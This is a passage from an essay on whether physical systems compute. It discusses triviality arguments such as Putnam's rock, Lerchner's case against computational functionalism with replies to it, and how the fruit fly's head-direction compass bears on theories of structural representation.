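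The paper strip fails this condition. Suppose an automaton tracks only whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. We cannot tell from its state "even" whether the last two inputs were both 1 or both 0, but we can tell from the strip. Putnam's rock has a similar problem, since we can infer from s3, but not from A, that the run is in its third minute. In a register, by contrast, 1.2 volts and 1.4 volts both indicate a 1 and carry no other information about the computation, provided that the exact voltage does not depend on what the register held before.

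Kersten (2026), reviewing Anderson and Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation*, sets out the book's three grades of computational description. A *weak* description maps physical states and their lawful transitions to computational ones. A *robust* description also meets the information condition, and a *strong* one also requires that an agent could use the system for computing. Anderson and Piccinini classify a construction like Chalmers's as weak, and deny that a system computes unless it has a robust description. So they reject even the modest claim that every physical system computes something.

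The condition gives a principled reason to exclude the rock without relying on an interpreter. But it is not a theory of content, because swapping one set of labels for another, one for one, leaves the amount of information unchanged. The condition therefore does not determine whether 11111011 stands for 251 or −5.

It is also unclear how well the account applies to brains. Kersten notes that the book says little about how neuroscientists and cognitive scientists use computational models, and wonders what role remains for Piccinini's earlier account based on mechanisms. Chirimuuta (2024), in *The Case Against Medium Independence*, disputes Anderson and Piccinini's assumption that most signalling in the brain is *medium independent*, meaning roughly that only its organisation matters, not its material. Anderson and Piccinini do not think computation explains everything about the mind. They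 argue that consciousness probably also involves physical qualities that a computational description leaves out, though Kersten finds this argument hasty.

### Accepting the rock's computations

Another response is to accept Putnam's theorem. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, keeps the simple mapping account without restrictions, so a bucket of water implements whatever program describes the human mind. This is absurd only if implementing that program is sufficient for having a mind, and Schweizer rejects that assumption. He would agree that the bucket runs the program but see no significance in it, because the bucket does nothing that a theory of the mind needs to explain.

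The restrictions apply again when scientists want to explain something. A model of a drinks machine must have real coins as inputs and real cans as outputs, and its internal steps must match the causal path from coin to can. Schweizer treats these as requirements on the explanation, not as part of the definition of computation. Treating a desktop computer as a computing device greatly improves our predictions about it, while treating a stone as one does not, and this difference is objective.

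Schweizer's standard for a computational explanation is in some ways stricter than usual. Neuroscientists say that a system in the brain integrates eye-velocity signals to produce a signal for eye position. Schweizer replies that this account is not yet properly computational, because it gives the function but not the steps by which the brain computes it. He also regards meaning as an addition to computation, because the symbols in a procedure can always be interpreted in several ways. His response therefore removes the threat to the science of the mind, but it does not answer the question of what gives a brain's states their content.

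Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, also allows that every sufficiently complex system implements every computation, but only relative to a *labelling scheme*, a way of grouping its physical states and assigning values to the groups. Putnam's rock needs a new scheme for each automaton. Curtis-Trudel compares this with the logician Gottlob Frege's example of a pile of cards, which is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs. Nobody concludes from this that counting is trivial, because there is a right answer once we know what to count. Similarly, whether a circuit computes AND is an empirical question once an engineer has decided which voltages count as 1.

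Anderson and Piccinini prefer a different comparison, which Curtis-Trudel discusses in *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism*. They liken saying that a rock runs every program to saying that a block of marble already is every statue someone could carve from it. In their reply to Curtis-Trudel, they agree that there are several legitimate ways to divide up the same object, but insist that the rock's labels capture nothing about its structure or behaviour. Neither side thinks the labels are useful for understanding the rock, and they disagree mostly about whether to call its activity computation.

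### Where the answer comes from

Suppose someone wants to use the rock to add 251 and 7. They label its state at 12:00 "251 + 7" and wait until 12:06 to read the result. But the state they find then has no label, and to label it correctly they must already know that the sum is 258. As Curtis-Trudel points out, the argument that rocks compute everything relies on little more than the rock having enough different states. The sum comes entirely from the person who makes the mapping, so the rock carries no information about it.

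For the same reason, such mappings can fit any past event but predict nothing. Curtis-Trudel gives the example of a robot crossing an obstacle course. Whichever path it takes, we can afterwards find a mapping on which it was running an algorithm that leads to that path. We could not have used that mapping to predict the path, because we had to know the path to choose the mapping.

Fixing the labels in advance is not enough. Someone could draw up a table that assigns the first thousand digits of π to the first thousand ticks of a clock, and it would give the correct digit at each tick on every run. But whoever wrote the table had to calculate the digits some other way, and anyone who has the table can read them without the clock. The labels for the paper strip have the same problem, because we had to run the prime tester ourselves to choose them. A machine that stored the table would be different,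 because the digits would be part of its physical state.

The rods were different too, because their measured lengths give the length of the joined pair before anyone joins them. Shared structure is useful only if the mapping doesn't depend on knowing the result beforehand.

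## One voltage trace read as music or as share prices

A rock's computations come entirely from whoever labels its states. Lerchner (2026) argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that the same is true of an electronic device, even though its stable, repeatable voltages make it seem a better candidate for having a computation of its own. He imagines a device stepping through a fixed series of voltages. With one key, the series is Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. With another, it is the same melody backwards and upside down (a retrograde inversion), and with a third it is a stream of share prices. According to Lerchner, nothing in the voltages favours any of these readings.

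The first eight notes of the symphony, ignoring their lengths, are enough to try this out.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volts | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Beethoven's Fifth | G | G | G | E♭ | F | F | F | D |
| Upside down | D | D | D | F♯ | E | E | E | G |
| Share price in pence | 104 | 104 | 104 | 102 | 103 | 103 | 103 | 101 |
| Retrograde inversion | G | E | E | E | F♯ | D | D | D |

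A key that gives every voltage one meaning is enough to read the trace as the melody, its upside-down version or the prices. For the retrograde inversion, the key must also include the step number, because 4 volts would have to mean G at step 1 and E at step 2. Putnam's labels for the rock depended on the time in much the same way.

Anyone can read 4 volts as 104 pence, but that does not make 104 pence the price of an actual share. If a stock exchange's data feed had produced the voltages, we would have good reason to call them prices, even if someone played them through a loudspeaker. So Lerchner is right that the voltages alone give us no reason to prefer one reading, but the history of the trace might.

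### From symbols to experience

Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who presents the argument as his own and not his employer's, uses the example to argue against *computational functionalism*, the view that running the right computation is enough for conscious experience. The argument has six steps:

1. At the scale of chips and living cells, physical quantities such as voltage vary continuously. Nature does not sort them into a finite set of symbols.
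2. Computation operates on symbols from a finite alphabet.
3. A range of voltages becomes a symbol only when someone treats all the voltages in it as the same and assigns them to a place in the alphabet.
4. Whoever does this needs concepts, and concepts come from experience.
5. Every computation therefore presupposes a being that already has experience.
6. Computation therefore cannot be what produces experience.

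Lerchner calls the work in step 3 *alphabetization*, and the being that does it the *mapmaker*. He distinguishes alphabetization from a transistor settling at, say, 5 volts, which is purely physical. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is also a physical event, but if both voltages count as the same symbol, nothing has happened in the computation.

Lerchner illustrates step 4 with the concept of red. Someone sees many red things and extracts what the experiences have in common. A computer program can also sort images into clusters, one of which contains the red ones. But Lerchner argues that if the program has no experience of red, the cluster is only a dense region in a mathematical space. He therefore reverses the functionalist order of explanation, in which physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness. In his, physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts,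 and concepts to computation.

### Searle's wall

John Searle had made a similar argument decades earlier. In his Chinese room thought experiment of 1980, a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that *syntax*, the rule-governed handling of symbols, is not enough for meaning. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he went further and argued that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. Physics describes masses, charges and forces, but nothing is a symbol because of its mass or charge alone.

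Searle illustrated this with the wall behind him. It contains so many moving molecules that some pattern of their movements has the same structure as the word processor WordStar. If the wall is big enough, it runs every program, including any that the brain runs.

Chalmers's requirement that a system must also behave correctly in situations that never arise excludes the wall. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation might exclude it, but he did not think this would help. In his view, something is a symbol, in a working computer as much as in a wall, only because someone treats it as one, much as an object is a chair because people use it for sitting. Lerchner mainly adds the claim that whoever treats something as a symbol must have formed concepts from experience.

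### Bishop and Nasuto on mechanisms

Piccinini's mechanistic account seems to escape this argument because it does not appeal to content. Lerchner replies that someone must still group the mechanism's continuous states into digits. Bishop and Nasuto develop this reply from the view, typical among mechanists, that a brain and a chip could carry out the same computation. If so, they argue, the computation must be an abstract type to which both belong, rather than either object itself, and a mapmaker has to identify which systems belong to it. They accept that a good model must match the causes at work in the mechanism, but say that this only makes the map more accurate.

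This does not show that the computation depends on an observer. "Longer than 30 centimetres" is also an abstract type, and some rods belong to it whether or not anyone has sorted them.

Bishop and Nasuto also argue that an organism's states matter to it because it must keep itself alive. Nasuto and colleagues built a mobile robot controlled by rat neurons growing on a grid of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's surroundings and sent commands back, but the system showed no sign of understanding or of pursuing its own aims. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that living tissue is not enough for a system's states to matter to it. The experiment is weak evidence that the need to stay alive makes the difference, because a small culture in a dish lacks many other things that a rat has, including most of its brain.

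The idea is still useful for explaining error. The greenhouse controller makes mistakes only by the standard of an owner who wants living plants. An animal that mistakes a stone for food goes hungry, so its own needs may provide a standard. But this argument differs from the one about maps because it requires a system to have something at stake, and a system could need no mapmaker and still have nothing at stake.

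### Labels, variables and grain

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) accept that the names we give to voltages are arbitrary, but they object that Lerchner treats three tasks as one. They sort these into three tiers.

- **Choosing labels** means deciding, for example, whether 4 volts stands for G or for 104 pence. This is entirely up to the interpreter.
- **Choosing variables** means deciding where the system begins and ends, which quantities to measure and which interventions to consider. A scientist studying a brain might record firing rates or membrane voltages. People make these choices, but evidence can count against them.
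- **Finding the grain** means working out how finely to divide the system's states. Ma and Kanai argue that the system's own dynamics determine this once someone has chosen the variables and a criterion for comparing grains.

One such criterion is *effective information*, a measure associated with the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. To calculate it, we set the system to each of its states equally often and ask how many bits of information its next state carries about the one we set. Suppose a circuit has four voltage levels, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it jumps at random to one of those three, and from D it stays at D. If we treat the four levels as separate states, the effective information is about 0.81 bits. If we group A, B and C into one state, we can always tell from the next state which of the two states we set, so the effective information is 1 bit, the highest of any grouping. The measure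 therefore favours the two-state description, whatever we call the states.

The two-state description scores higher only because we chose to set the two *groups* equally often. If we set the four *voltages* equally often instead, both descriptions give 0.81 bits. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that different criteria can select different grains and that choosing between criteria depends partly on one's theory of consciousness. They claim only that the answer is objective once someone has made these choices.

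A defender of Lerchner could object that choosing which interventions to consider is just choosing another alphabet. Ma and Kanai reply that a label cannot be mistaken in the way a grouping of voltages can. Treating 2.0 and 2.1 volts as the same state implies that they have the same effects on later states, which an engineer can test by applying each voltage, whereas calling 4 volts "G" implies nothing about the circuit. This seems a good reply to the claim that every choice of description is arbitrary, although several descriptions may still fit the evidence.

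### A network and a lookup table

Ma and Kanai's *intrinsic computational functionalism* holds that if consciousness depends on computation, it depends on an organisation that the system has regardless of how anyone labels it. They propose two criteria for such an organisation. The *relabelling criterion* requires that it stay the same when we rename the system's variables without changing how they behave. They compare this to a triangle, whose angles don't change when we swap the x- and y-axes. The *intervention criterion* requires that the system's variables constrain one another, and that these constraints show in how the system responds when someone forces a variable to change.

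They apply both criteria to an *attractor network*, a set of connected units that settles into stable patterns. The physicist John Hopfield described a well-known version in 1982. A small example has four units, each either high or low. Units 1 and 2 push each other to match, as do units 3 and 4, and units in different pairs push each other to differ. The units update one at a time, each taking the value that most of the other three push it towards. The pattern high-high-low-low is therefore stable. If someone forces unit 2 to low and then lets go, the other three push it back to high. If someone forces units 2, 3 and 4 to the wrong values, the network settles into the opposite pattern, low-low-high-high.

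Renaming the units, along with their connections, leaves these facts unchanged, so the network meets the relabelling criterion. It also meets the intervention criterion, because each unit affects the others and a forced change has a characteristic result.

A lookup table could list all sixteen starting patterns and, for a fixed order of updates, the pattern into which the network settles from each. Unlike the network, the table does not settle into anything. If someone alters one entry, that answer changes and the other entries do not correct it. The table therefore fails the intervention criterion, even though it gives the same answers as the network.

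Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, use the same contrast to correct their earlier theory. That theory defined a system's states only by its future outputs, so it could treat a suitably complete table and a network as equivalent. Their revised definition also includes measurements of internal parts and the effects of intervening on them.

Neither criterion determines what the network's patterns represent. High-high-low-low could stand for "door open" or for a musical chord. Swapping high and low in all four units is also an automorphism, because it preserves every push towards matching or differing. The network's organisation therefore gives it two opposite stable patterns but doesn't determine which of them means "yes".

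Representation also does not always require meeting the intervention criterion. Ma and Kanai point out that a bimetallic strip, like the one in an old thermostat, fails this criterion because it lacks several variables that constrain one another. Yet many philosophers would count its bending as at least a sign of temperature. Ma and Kanai offer their criteria as minimum conditions for a computation that might matter to consciousness, not as a theory of content.

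### Does a symbol need a mapmaker?

Step 3 of Lerchner's argument combines grouping voltages with naming the groups, but a circuit can do the grouping on its own. Suppose a lamp lights after an odd number of pulses and goes out after an even number. On Kanai and Ma's earlier definition, two internal states count as the same if the lamp would behave the same way after every possible sequence of further pulses. The states after two and four pulses therefore belong to one group, even if their exact voltages differ. Someone had to choose the lamp as the output, but that choice did not make the circuit treat the two states alike.

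Lerchner's reply to another objection strengthens the same point. If symbols need a reader, a brain might seem to need a reader inside it, who would need another reader in turn. Lerchner answers that the mapmaker is the whole organism. Its metabolism filters its surroundings into discrete states, so the organism does not choose how to divide them. But then a physical process can divide continuous quantities without a prior concept of the result, and Lerchner needs a further reason why a metabolism can do this and a circuit cannot. He says that the organism is a living subject of experience, but this assumes experience at the step that was meant to show why experience is necessary.

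Step 5 confuses a description with what it describes. Cartographers draw contour lines and choose the height interval between them, but the hill would be just as steep without cartographers. Likewise, the greenhouse heater comes on however people describe the controller's voltages. If Lerchner insists that "computation" refers only to the description, step 5 is true by definition, but functionalists can restate their view in terms of the circuit's causal organisation, and the argument no longer applies to it.

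Even if every computation needed a mapmaker, step 6 would need further argument. An egg has to come from a hen, yet it can hatch into another hen. A machine that depends on its engineers' experience might likewise produce experience of its own. At most, step 5 shows that computation could not have produced the *first* experience. Lerchner's case against machine experience also relies on a separate claim, that a computation's content has no causal power, because voltage makes a logic gate switch regardless of what its symbols stand for. But a neuron also fires because its voltage crosses a threshold, so the causal role of voltage cannot by itself show that brains have content and chips lack it.

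### Representation without symbols

Even if Lerchner is right that physics contains no symbols, some things might still represent others on their own, because not every representation uses a finite alphabet. The Marshall Islands stick chart does not, and neither does a mercury column, which indicates temperature by its height. Lerchner extends his argument to such cases with an analogue clock, which he says is only moving metal until someone reads its hands as a time. That is plausible for clocks, since people make them to be read, but less plausible for a state inside an animal that guides the animal's movements without anyone reading it.

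Lerchner holds that an organism's concepts have original content because they consist of physical states formed through experience. He therefore disagrees with other theories of content mostly about step 4. His example of red favours his view, since someone who has never seen red plausibly lacks part of the concept. But it is less clear what shared experience would provide the concept of −5, and the example does not show that a state must involve experience to be about something.

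Lerchner's own remarks about robots suggest that a robot could have a state that refers to a cup without being conscious of the cup. He denies that sensors would give a robot experience, but he accepts that they would help connect its symbols to things outside it. This leaves open whether the robot's designers would also have to contribute to the state's content.

Simulation also matters differently for content and for consciousness. Lerchner points out that a computer simulating photosynthesis produces no glucose, and argues that simulating a brain would likewise produce no experience. Ma and Kanai reply that glucose requires particular chemistry, but that whether consciousness does is still an open question. They add that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation must say which relevant causal structure it lacks. Neither paper claims that today's computers are conscious, and Lerchner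 allows that an artificial system could be, if it had the right physical constitution. The glucose analogy is much weaker for representation, because a street plan on a screen is still a street plan and can guide or mislead a visitor just as a paper one can.

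## The compass in a fruit fly's brain

A fruit fly steers by a pattern of activity in its own brain. Unlike a clock, this pattern is useful without anyone reading it. The pattern occurs in neurons called *compass neurons*, which receive input in a ring of tissue near the centre of the brain, the *ellipsoid body*. Each compass neuron receives input in its own wedge of the ring. At any moment, the neurons in one part of the ring are much more active than the rest. Neuroscientists call this patch of activity the *bump*. When the fly turns, the bump moves around the ring.

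Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, watched the bump in flies walking on the spot. They fixed each fly's head under a microscope and placed its feet on a ball floating on air. The compass neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. A curved screen around the fly showed a bright vertical stripe. Whenever the fly turned on the ball, a computer moved the stripe the other way, as a distant landmark would appear to move if the fly were really turning.

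In 15 flies, a single bump about 82 degrees wide moved around the ring with the stripe. The researchers could reliably work out the stripe's direction from the bump, but only after correcting for an offset that differed from fly to fly. With the stripe straight ahead, the bump might be at the top of the ring in one fly and at the bottom in another. A fly's offset occasionally changed between trials, but rarely during a trial.

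### Landmarks and darkness

Seelig and Jayaraman tested whether the bump could be a crude image of the stripe by showing nine flies a scene with several vertical and horizontal stripes, which should have produced a wider and more complicated image. They still saw one bump, about 85 degrees wide. Two identical stripes on opposite sides also produced one bump, though it occasionally switched from one offset to another. A compass that locks on to a single landmark might well do this when two landmarks look the same.

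Normally, the stripe and the fly's own movements give the same information about direction. The researchers made them disagree by suddenly shifting the stripe by 60 or 120 degrees. Over 50 shifts in six flies, the bump tended to follow the stripe and keep its old offset from it, although this sometimes took a while. When the researchers changed how far the stripe moved for a given turn on the ball, the bump again mostly followed the stripe.

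In complete darkness, the bump still moved as the fly turned, but its errors built up over time, as they do for any navigator who tracks direction only by adding up turns. When a fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes held its place for more than 30 seconds. Even if the bump faded, it tended to reappear in the same wedge when the fly moved again. Across 499 pauses, the average change in the bump's position was about 1 degree, but the standard deviation was about 44 degrees, so a single pause could leave the bump well away from where it had been.

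*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes a second group of neurons that carry the turning signal to the ring. Their activity reflects how fast the fly is turning, and they move the bump around the ring in the dark.

### Moving the bump with light

These observations leave open whether the compass neurons hold the heading themselves or merely copy activity from elsewhere. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested this by giving the compass neurons a light-sensitive protein, so that a laser could activate any chosen part of the ring. With the fly in darkness, they aimed the laser away from the existing bump. A new bump formed under the laser, and the old one disappeared. When they switched the laser off, the new bump settled at a normal level of activity and either stayed in place for several seconds or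 drifted slowly away. When they lit two places at once, lighting one strongly enough always suppressed the bump at the other.

Kim and colleagues concluded that the neurons are part of a *ring attractor*. Like the four-unit attractor network, it settles into stable patterns, but an ideal ring has one for every direction. Neighbouring neurons excite one another, which sustains the bump, and inhibition across the whole ring stops a second bump from surviving. The slow drift supports this explanation, because in a simpler circuit where the most active neuron wins, the bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* examines how a ring with only a few neurons can hold an accurate heading.

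An animal faces only one direction at a time, and it has to turn through the directions in between to reach another. Likewise, the ring has only one bump of activity at a time, and the bump moves through the positions in between to reach another. However, when tethered flies flew in the dark, the bump persisted but seldom followed their attempts to turn. Kim and colleagues suggest that the tether may have deprived the flies of normal feedback from the halteres, small organs that sense rotation.

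### Rotations of the body and of the bump

Write h for the fly's heading relative to its surroundings and b for the position of the bump. Both are angles, so 360 degrees is the same as 0. Ideally,

b(h) = h + c

where c is the offset. If the fly turns by r degrees, then

b(h + r) = b(h) + r

A rotation of the body therefore corresponds to an equal rotation of the bump, so the mapping from headings to bump positions is an isomorphism that preserves rotations. The second equation also determines the whole mapping except for c. Once we know the bump's position for one heading, we can work out its position for any other from the angle between the two headings. But we can't work out c from the rotations alone, because adding the same angle to every position is an automorphism of the circle.

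The real compass only approximates this. Also, the bump and the scene move through the same fraction of a full turn, but not always through the same number of degrees. Seelig and Jayaraman's screen covered only 270 degrees, and the stripe jumped across the gap behind the fly. The scene therefore returned to its starting point after rotating by 270 degrees, while the bump went once around the whole ring.

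The ring shape isn't essential either. According to *Estimating orientation in natural scenes*, the corresponding part of the brain is an arc in locusts and bees, and mammals have similar cells spread across several brain regions. These animals share an order among patterns of activity, which need not match the physical layout of the neurons.

Flies learn their offsets, and Abbott (2021) describes a likely mechanism in lecture slides. Visual neurons inhibit the compass neurons. With experience, the inhibition from each view becomes weakest at the place where the bump usually is when the fly sees that view. When the fly sees the same view again, the bump settles there.

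### Steering towards a goal

Flies use the compass to steer even though its offset is arbitrary. They often walk in a straight line at some arbitrary angle to a distant landmark, and according to Rockefeller University's *How fruit flies control the brain's "steering wheel"*, flies with defective compass neurons cannot do this. Yet a bump at the top of the ring can mean any heading, so its position alone can't determine which way the fly should turn.

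Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, found a second bump, in a neighbouring structure called the fan-shaped body, that tracks the direction the fly is trying to go. While a fly was holding a course, they suddenly moved the landmark by 90 degrees and kept it there for two seconds. They then looked at trials in which the fly turned back to its old course, since its goal had presumably not changed. The compass bump moved by about 90 degrees, but on average the goal bump stayed where it was. There were only 14 such trials for the compass and 17 for the goal.

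The researchers also moved the goal bump with a laser. They switched it between two places about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart, which should have corresponded to goals about 173 degrees apart. In 16 flies, the two courses differed by 166 degrees on average. The course for a given laser position varied from fly to fly, just as the compass offset does. This suggests that the goal signal uses the same offset as the compass. If so, the offset cancels when the brain compares them. For a goal g,

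(g + c) − (h + c) = g − h

Two flies with different offsets illustrate this. Both are heading at 90 degrees and want to go at 120, measured clockwise.

| | Fly 1 | Fly 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 40° | 200° |
| Heading bump | 130° | 290° |
| Goal bump | 160° | 320° |
| Difference | 30° | 30° |
| Correct turn | 30° right | 30° right |

The offset would cause an error only if the heading and goal signals had different offsets. If the first fly's heading bump were combined with the second fly's goal bump, the difference would be 190 degrees, and the shortest turn would be 170 degrees to the left.

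If the compass were reversed, so that both bumps moved anticlockwise when they should move clockwise, and everything downstream stayed the same, the difference would be −30 degrees. The fly would then turn left, away from its goal. The steering circuit therefore fixes which direction around the ring counts as clockwise, but not where the circle starts.

Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, worked out how the fly's brain compares its heading with its goal. Three groups of cells receive the same goal signal, but the wiring shifts each group's copy of the heading signal by a different amount. In the paper's model, the shifts are 67.5 degrees to either side and 180 degrees. Each group is most active when its shifted heading matches the goal, so one group is most active when the fly faces left of its goal, and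 it drives turns to the right. Another does the reverse.

Those two groups would balance when the fly faced its goal, but also when it faced exactly the opposite way, so the fly might keep going the wrong way. The third group, which is most active when the fly faces away from its goal, prevents this by making turns faster. When the researchers activated this group artificially, flies turned, though often in an unpredictable direction.

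### Adding vectors

A fly does not always travel in the direction it faces, because wind can push it sideways. Lyu, Abbott and Maimon found a third bump that tracks the direction of travel (*Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, 2022). They showed tethered flies moving dots that simulated drifting in six directions. The angle between this bump and the compass bump matched the simulated angle between travel and heading.

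The fly's brain computes the direction of travel by adding vectors, which are quantities with a length and a direction. It can represent a vector with length L and direction θ as a wave of activity across a row of neurons. At position x, the height of the wave is

L cos(x − θ)

where negative values mean activity below a baseline. Suppose we add a movement of 3 steps at 0 degrees to one of 4 steps at 90 degrees.

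| Position | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps at 0° | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 steps at 90° | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | −3 | −4 |

The last row is the wave for 5 steps at about 53 degrees, which is where someone who took both walks would end up. Adding the waves position by position therefore adds the vectors:

wave(v + w) = wave(v) + wave(w)

The fly's neurons do the adding that a person did with the rods. They add four vectors, which represent the fly's movement along two forward and two backward diagonals of its body, each rotated by the fly's current heading. Lyu and colleagues measured the heights of the four waves and added them, assuming that all four contribute equally. The result closely predicted the third bump's position, without any adjustable parameters. *Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space* (Lu, Behbahani and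 Hamburg, 2022) reported a similar conversion in two of the same cell types.

Reversing a vector is also simple, because it only requires shifting the wave by half a circle. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* identifies wiring that could do this, and *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* proposes a way for neurons to do it without changing their wiring.

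When Lyu and colleagues silenced the compass neurons, a bump of activity remained in cells that normally track the fly's direction of travel, but it no longer followed the landmark. Evidently, a circuit can keep the form of a direction signal even when that signal no longer corresponds to any direction in the world.

### Resemblance that does some work

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie argued in 2004 that mental representation rests on *second-order* resemblance, in which relations among the representing vehicles match relations among the objects they represent. Two bump positions 30 degrees apart resemble two headings 30 degrees apart in this sense, although neither position resembles a heading on its own. On this view, a vehicle need not share properties with its object in the way that a paint sample shares its colour with a wall.

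In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), the psychologist C. R. Gallistel and the computer scientist Adam King define a representation more strictly, as a *functioning homomorphism*. The mapping must preserve structure, causal processes such as perception must set it up, and the brain must use it to produce behaviour that suits the world. In the fly, landmarks and turning signals set up the mapping, and the steering cells use it.

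In earlier work, which Artiga discusses, Gallistel also distinguished rich mappings from poor ones by the operations they support. The mapping between football players and their shirt numbers is poor. We can use the numbers to check whether the player who scored is the player who committed a foul, but we learn nothing about the team by adding two of them. The fly's mapping is much richer, since its circuits can rotate, add and compare directions.

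In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that an isomorphism matters to content only if the system *exploits* it, which requires a relation among the vehicles to affect later processing or behaviour. He adds this condition because isomorphisms are abundant, and even an obvious one may play no part in how a system uses its representations. The compass meets the condition because the steering cells respond to the angle between the heading bump and the goal bump, and that angle makes the fly turn.

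### How much use is enough?

Artiga shows that philosophers have meant at least five different things by "using a structure". On the weakest definition, a system uses a structure if a match between vehicles and objects helps explain the system's success. But this includes simple *detectors*, states that reliably occur when a certain condition is present. For example, a cricket may have a cell that fires rapidly when the cricket hears a hunting bat's ultrasound. The cell's two firing rates match the presence and absence of ultrasound, and the difference between the rates matches a difference in sound frequency. The match helps the cricket escape, but no part of the cricket compares the two rates.

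The second definition excludes the cricket's cell by requiring the system to use relations among the vehicles. Artiga applies a test suggested by several philosophers, which is to disturb those relations while leaving each vehicle paired with its own object. The cricket would escape just as well if the cell fired 100 times as fast for a bat as for silence, instead of 50 times, so the cricket does not use that relation.

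Suppose we ran the same test on the fly by swapping the bump positions for headings of 90 and 270 degrees. Each heading would still have its own position, so someone with the right table could still read the compass. But the steering cells compare angles, so the fly would turn the wrong way. The laser experiment provides some evidence for this, because a large shift of the goal bump changed the fly's course by nearly the expected angle. The experiment used only two laser positions, so it tested only one distance. Testing a range of distances would better show whether the whole structure matters.

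Each of Artiga's definitions adds a requirement to the one before it, and the compass meets at least the first four.

| Requirement | Artiga's example | The fly's compass |
|---|---|---|
| The match helps explain success | A cricket's bat detector | Bump positions match headings |
| The system uses relations among vehicles | A bee associating yellow with nectar | Steering depends on angles between bumps |
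| Some component responds to those relations | Neurons that detect when others fire together | Steering cells |
| The system performs various mathematical operations | An animal comparing a remembered view with the present one | Rotation, addition and comparison |
| It also works *offline*, without current input from its object | A rat rehearsing a route before running it | The bump persists in the dark, but this is not planning |

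Artiga doubts that structure is what makes the stricter cases such good examples of representation. Even a detector uses a structural match in the weak sense, so the extra features of the stricter cases may be the reason instead. Offline use, for instance, is impressive whatever makes it possible. Artiga also doubts that these features naturally occur together. A body clock can run for days without sunlight, yet it may only be a detector of the time.

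The compass provides a partial reply. Comparing two bumps produces the correct turn only because angles between bumps match angles between directions. Sensitivity to relations is therefore how the fly uses the structure, not a separate feature that happens to accompany it. The reply is less convincing for offline use, and a single example cannot show that all five features tend to occur together.

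### Biological function and error

When the bump drifts in the dark, the mapping alone does not justify saying that the fly's compass is wrong. If c can be any angle, we could say instead that the offset has changed and that the bump is as accurate as ever.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan uses biological function to explain how representations can be wrong, an approach called *teleosemantics*. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping is what helped earlier hearts survive and be copied, and it keeps that function even when it fails to pump. Representations have *consumers*, which are parts of a system or other animals that read the vehicles and act on them. Roughly, a vehicle represents whatever condition must hold for its consumers to succeed in the way that explains their past success. In a honeybee's dance, the angle to the vertical corresponds to the direction of nectar relative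 to the sun. If other bees follow the dance and find no nectar, the dance has misrepresented where the nectar is, even though the bees flew exactly as they would have after a correct dance.

The steering cells are consumers of the compass. They keep the fly on course in the normal way only if the angle between the bumps equals the angle between the fly's heading and its goal. If the heading bump drifts by 40 degrees and the goal bump does not, the fly ends up 40 degrees off course, and its compass is wrong. If both bumps shift together by 40 degrees, the fly still steers correctly, and we can treat the shift as a new offset. We can therefore tell an error from a harmless change by looking at the function of the steering cells, which we could not do from the equation for the mapping.

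A fly with its head fixed under a microscope never turns, yet the bump of neural activity in its brain still goes round. The bump is wrong throughout the experiment if it represents the body's rotation, but mostly right if it represents the angle between the fly and the landmark, which really does change. Outside laboratories the two usually change together, so natural selection may not determine which one the bump represents.

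### What the isomorphism adds

In Millikan's theory, isomorphism is the basic relation between representations and the world, and function accounts for error. Isomorphism also explains how a new vehicle can have content. Perhaps no bee has ever danced at exactly 84 degrees, but the rule that links dances to directions assigns a direction to that dance too.

Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, argues that function alone, not isomorphism, fixes content in this theory. His example is a music class in which each child comes with one parent. Pairing each child with their own parent is an isomorphism, but so is any other one-to-one pairing of the children with the adults, because the two sets have no structure to preserve.

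Adding structure does not help if we can choose the structure freely. Suppose the children sit in a circle, and an operation takes each child to the child on its left. For any pairing of children with adults, we can define a matching operation that goes from an adult to the child paired with them, then to the child on the left, then to the adult paired with that child. This works even if the adults are scattered around the room. Similarly, once biological function has assigned a direction to every dance, some isomorphism between dances and directions must exist, so requiring one adds nothing.

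This partly defends Millikan against critics who objected that isomorphisms are too common to determine content, since that objection fails if isomorphisms were not what determined it. Shea also thinks a more specific requirement could be useful, at least in explaining new vehicles. The correspondence between rotating a dance and rotating the direction of the nectar is a substantial fact, because rotation is a natural relation and not one we made up to fit.

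We could also pair headings with bump positions at random and define a strange operation on the positions to match turning, but the fly's neurons push the bump to the neighbouring wedge, and none of them perform that operation. The bump's function may determine that it represents heading, but we need the structure to explain how one circuit can steer correctly for combinations of heading and goal that no fly has met before.

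### Doing a representation's job

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey asked scientists to show that the states they call representations do the job of a representation. *Representations gone mental* (Morgan 2013) illustrates this demand with kidneys. If a physiologist said that kidneys use representations to filter blood, and then described the filtering, we would ask what the word "representation" had added. Ramsey's main requirements are that a representation must be about something, must be able to misrepresent, and must have content that is relevant to what it causes. A theory must also explain how a state meets these requirements without assuming a little interpreter inside the head.

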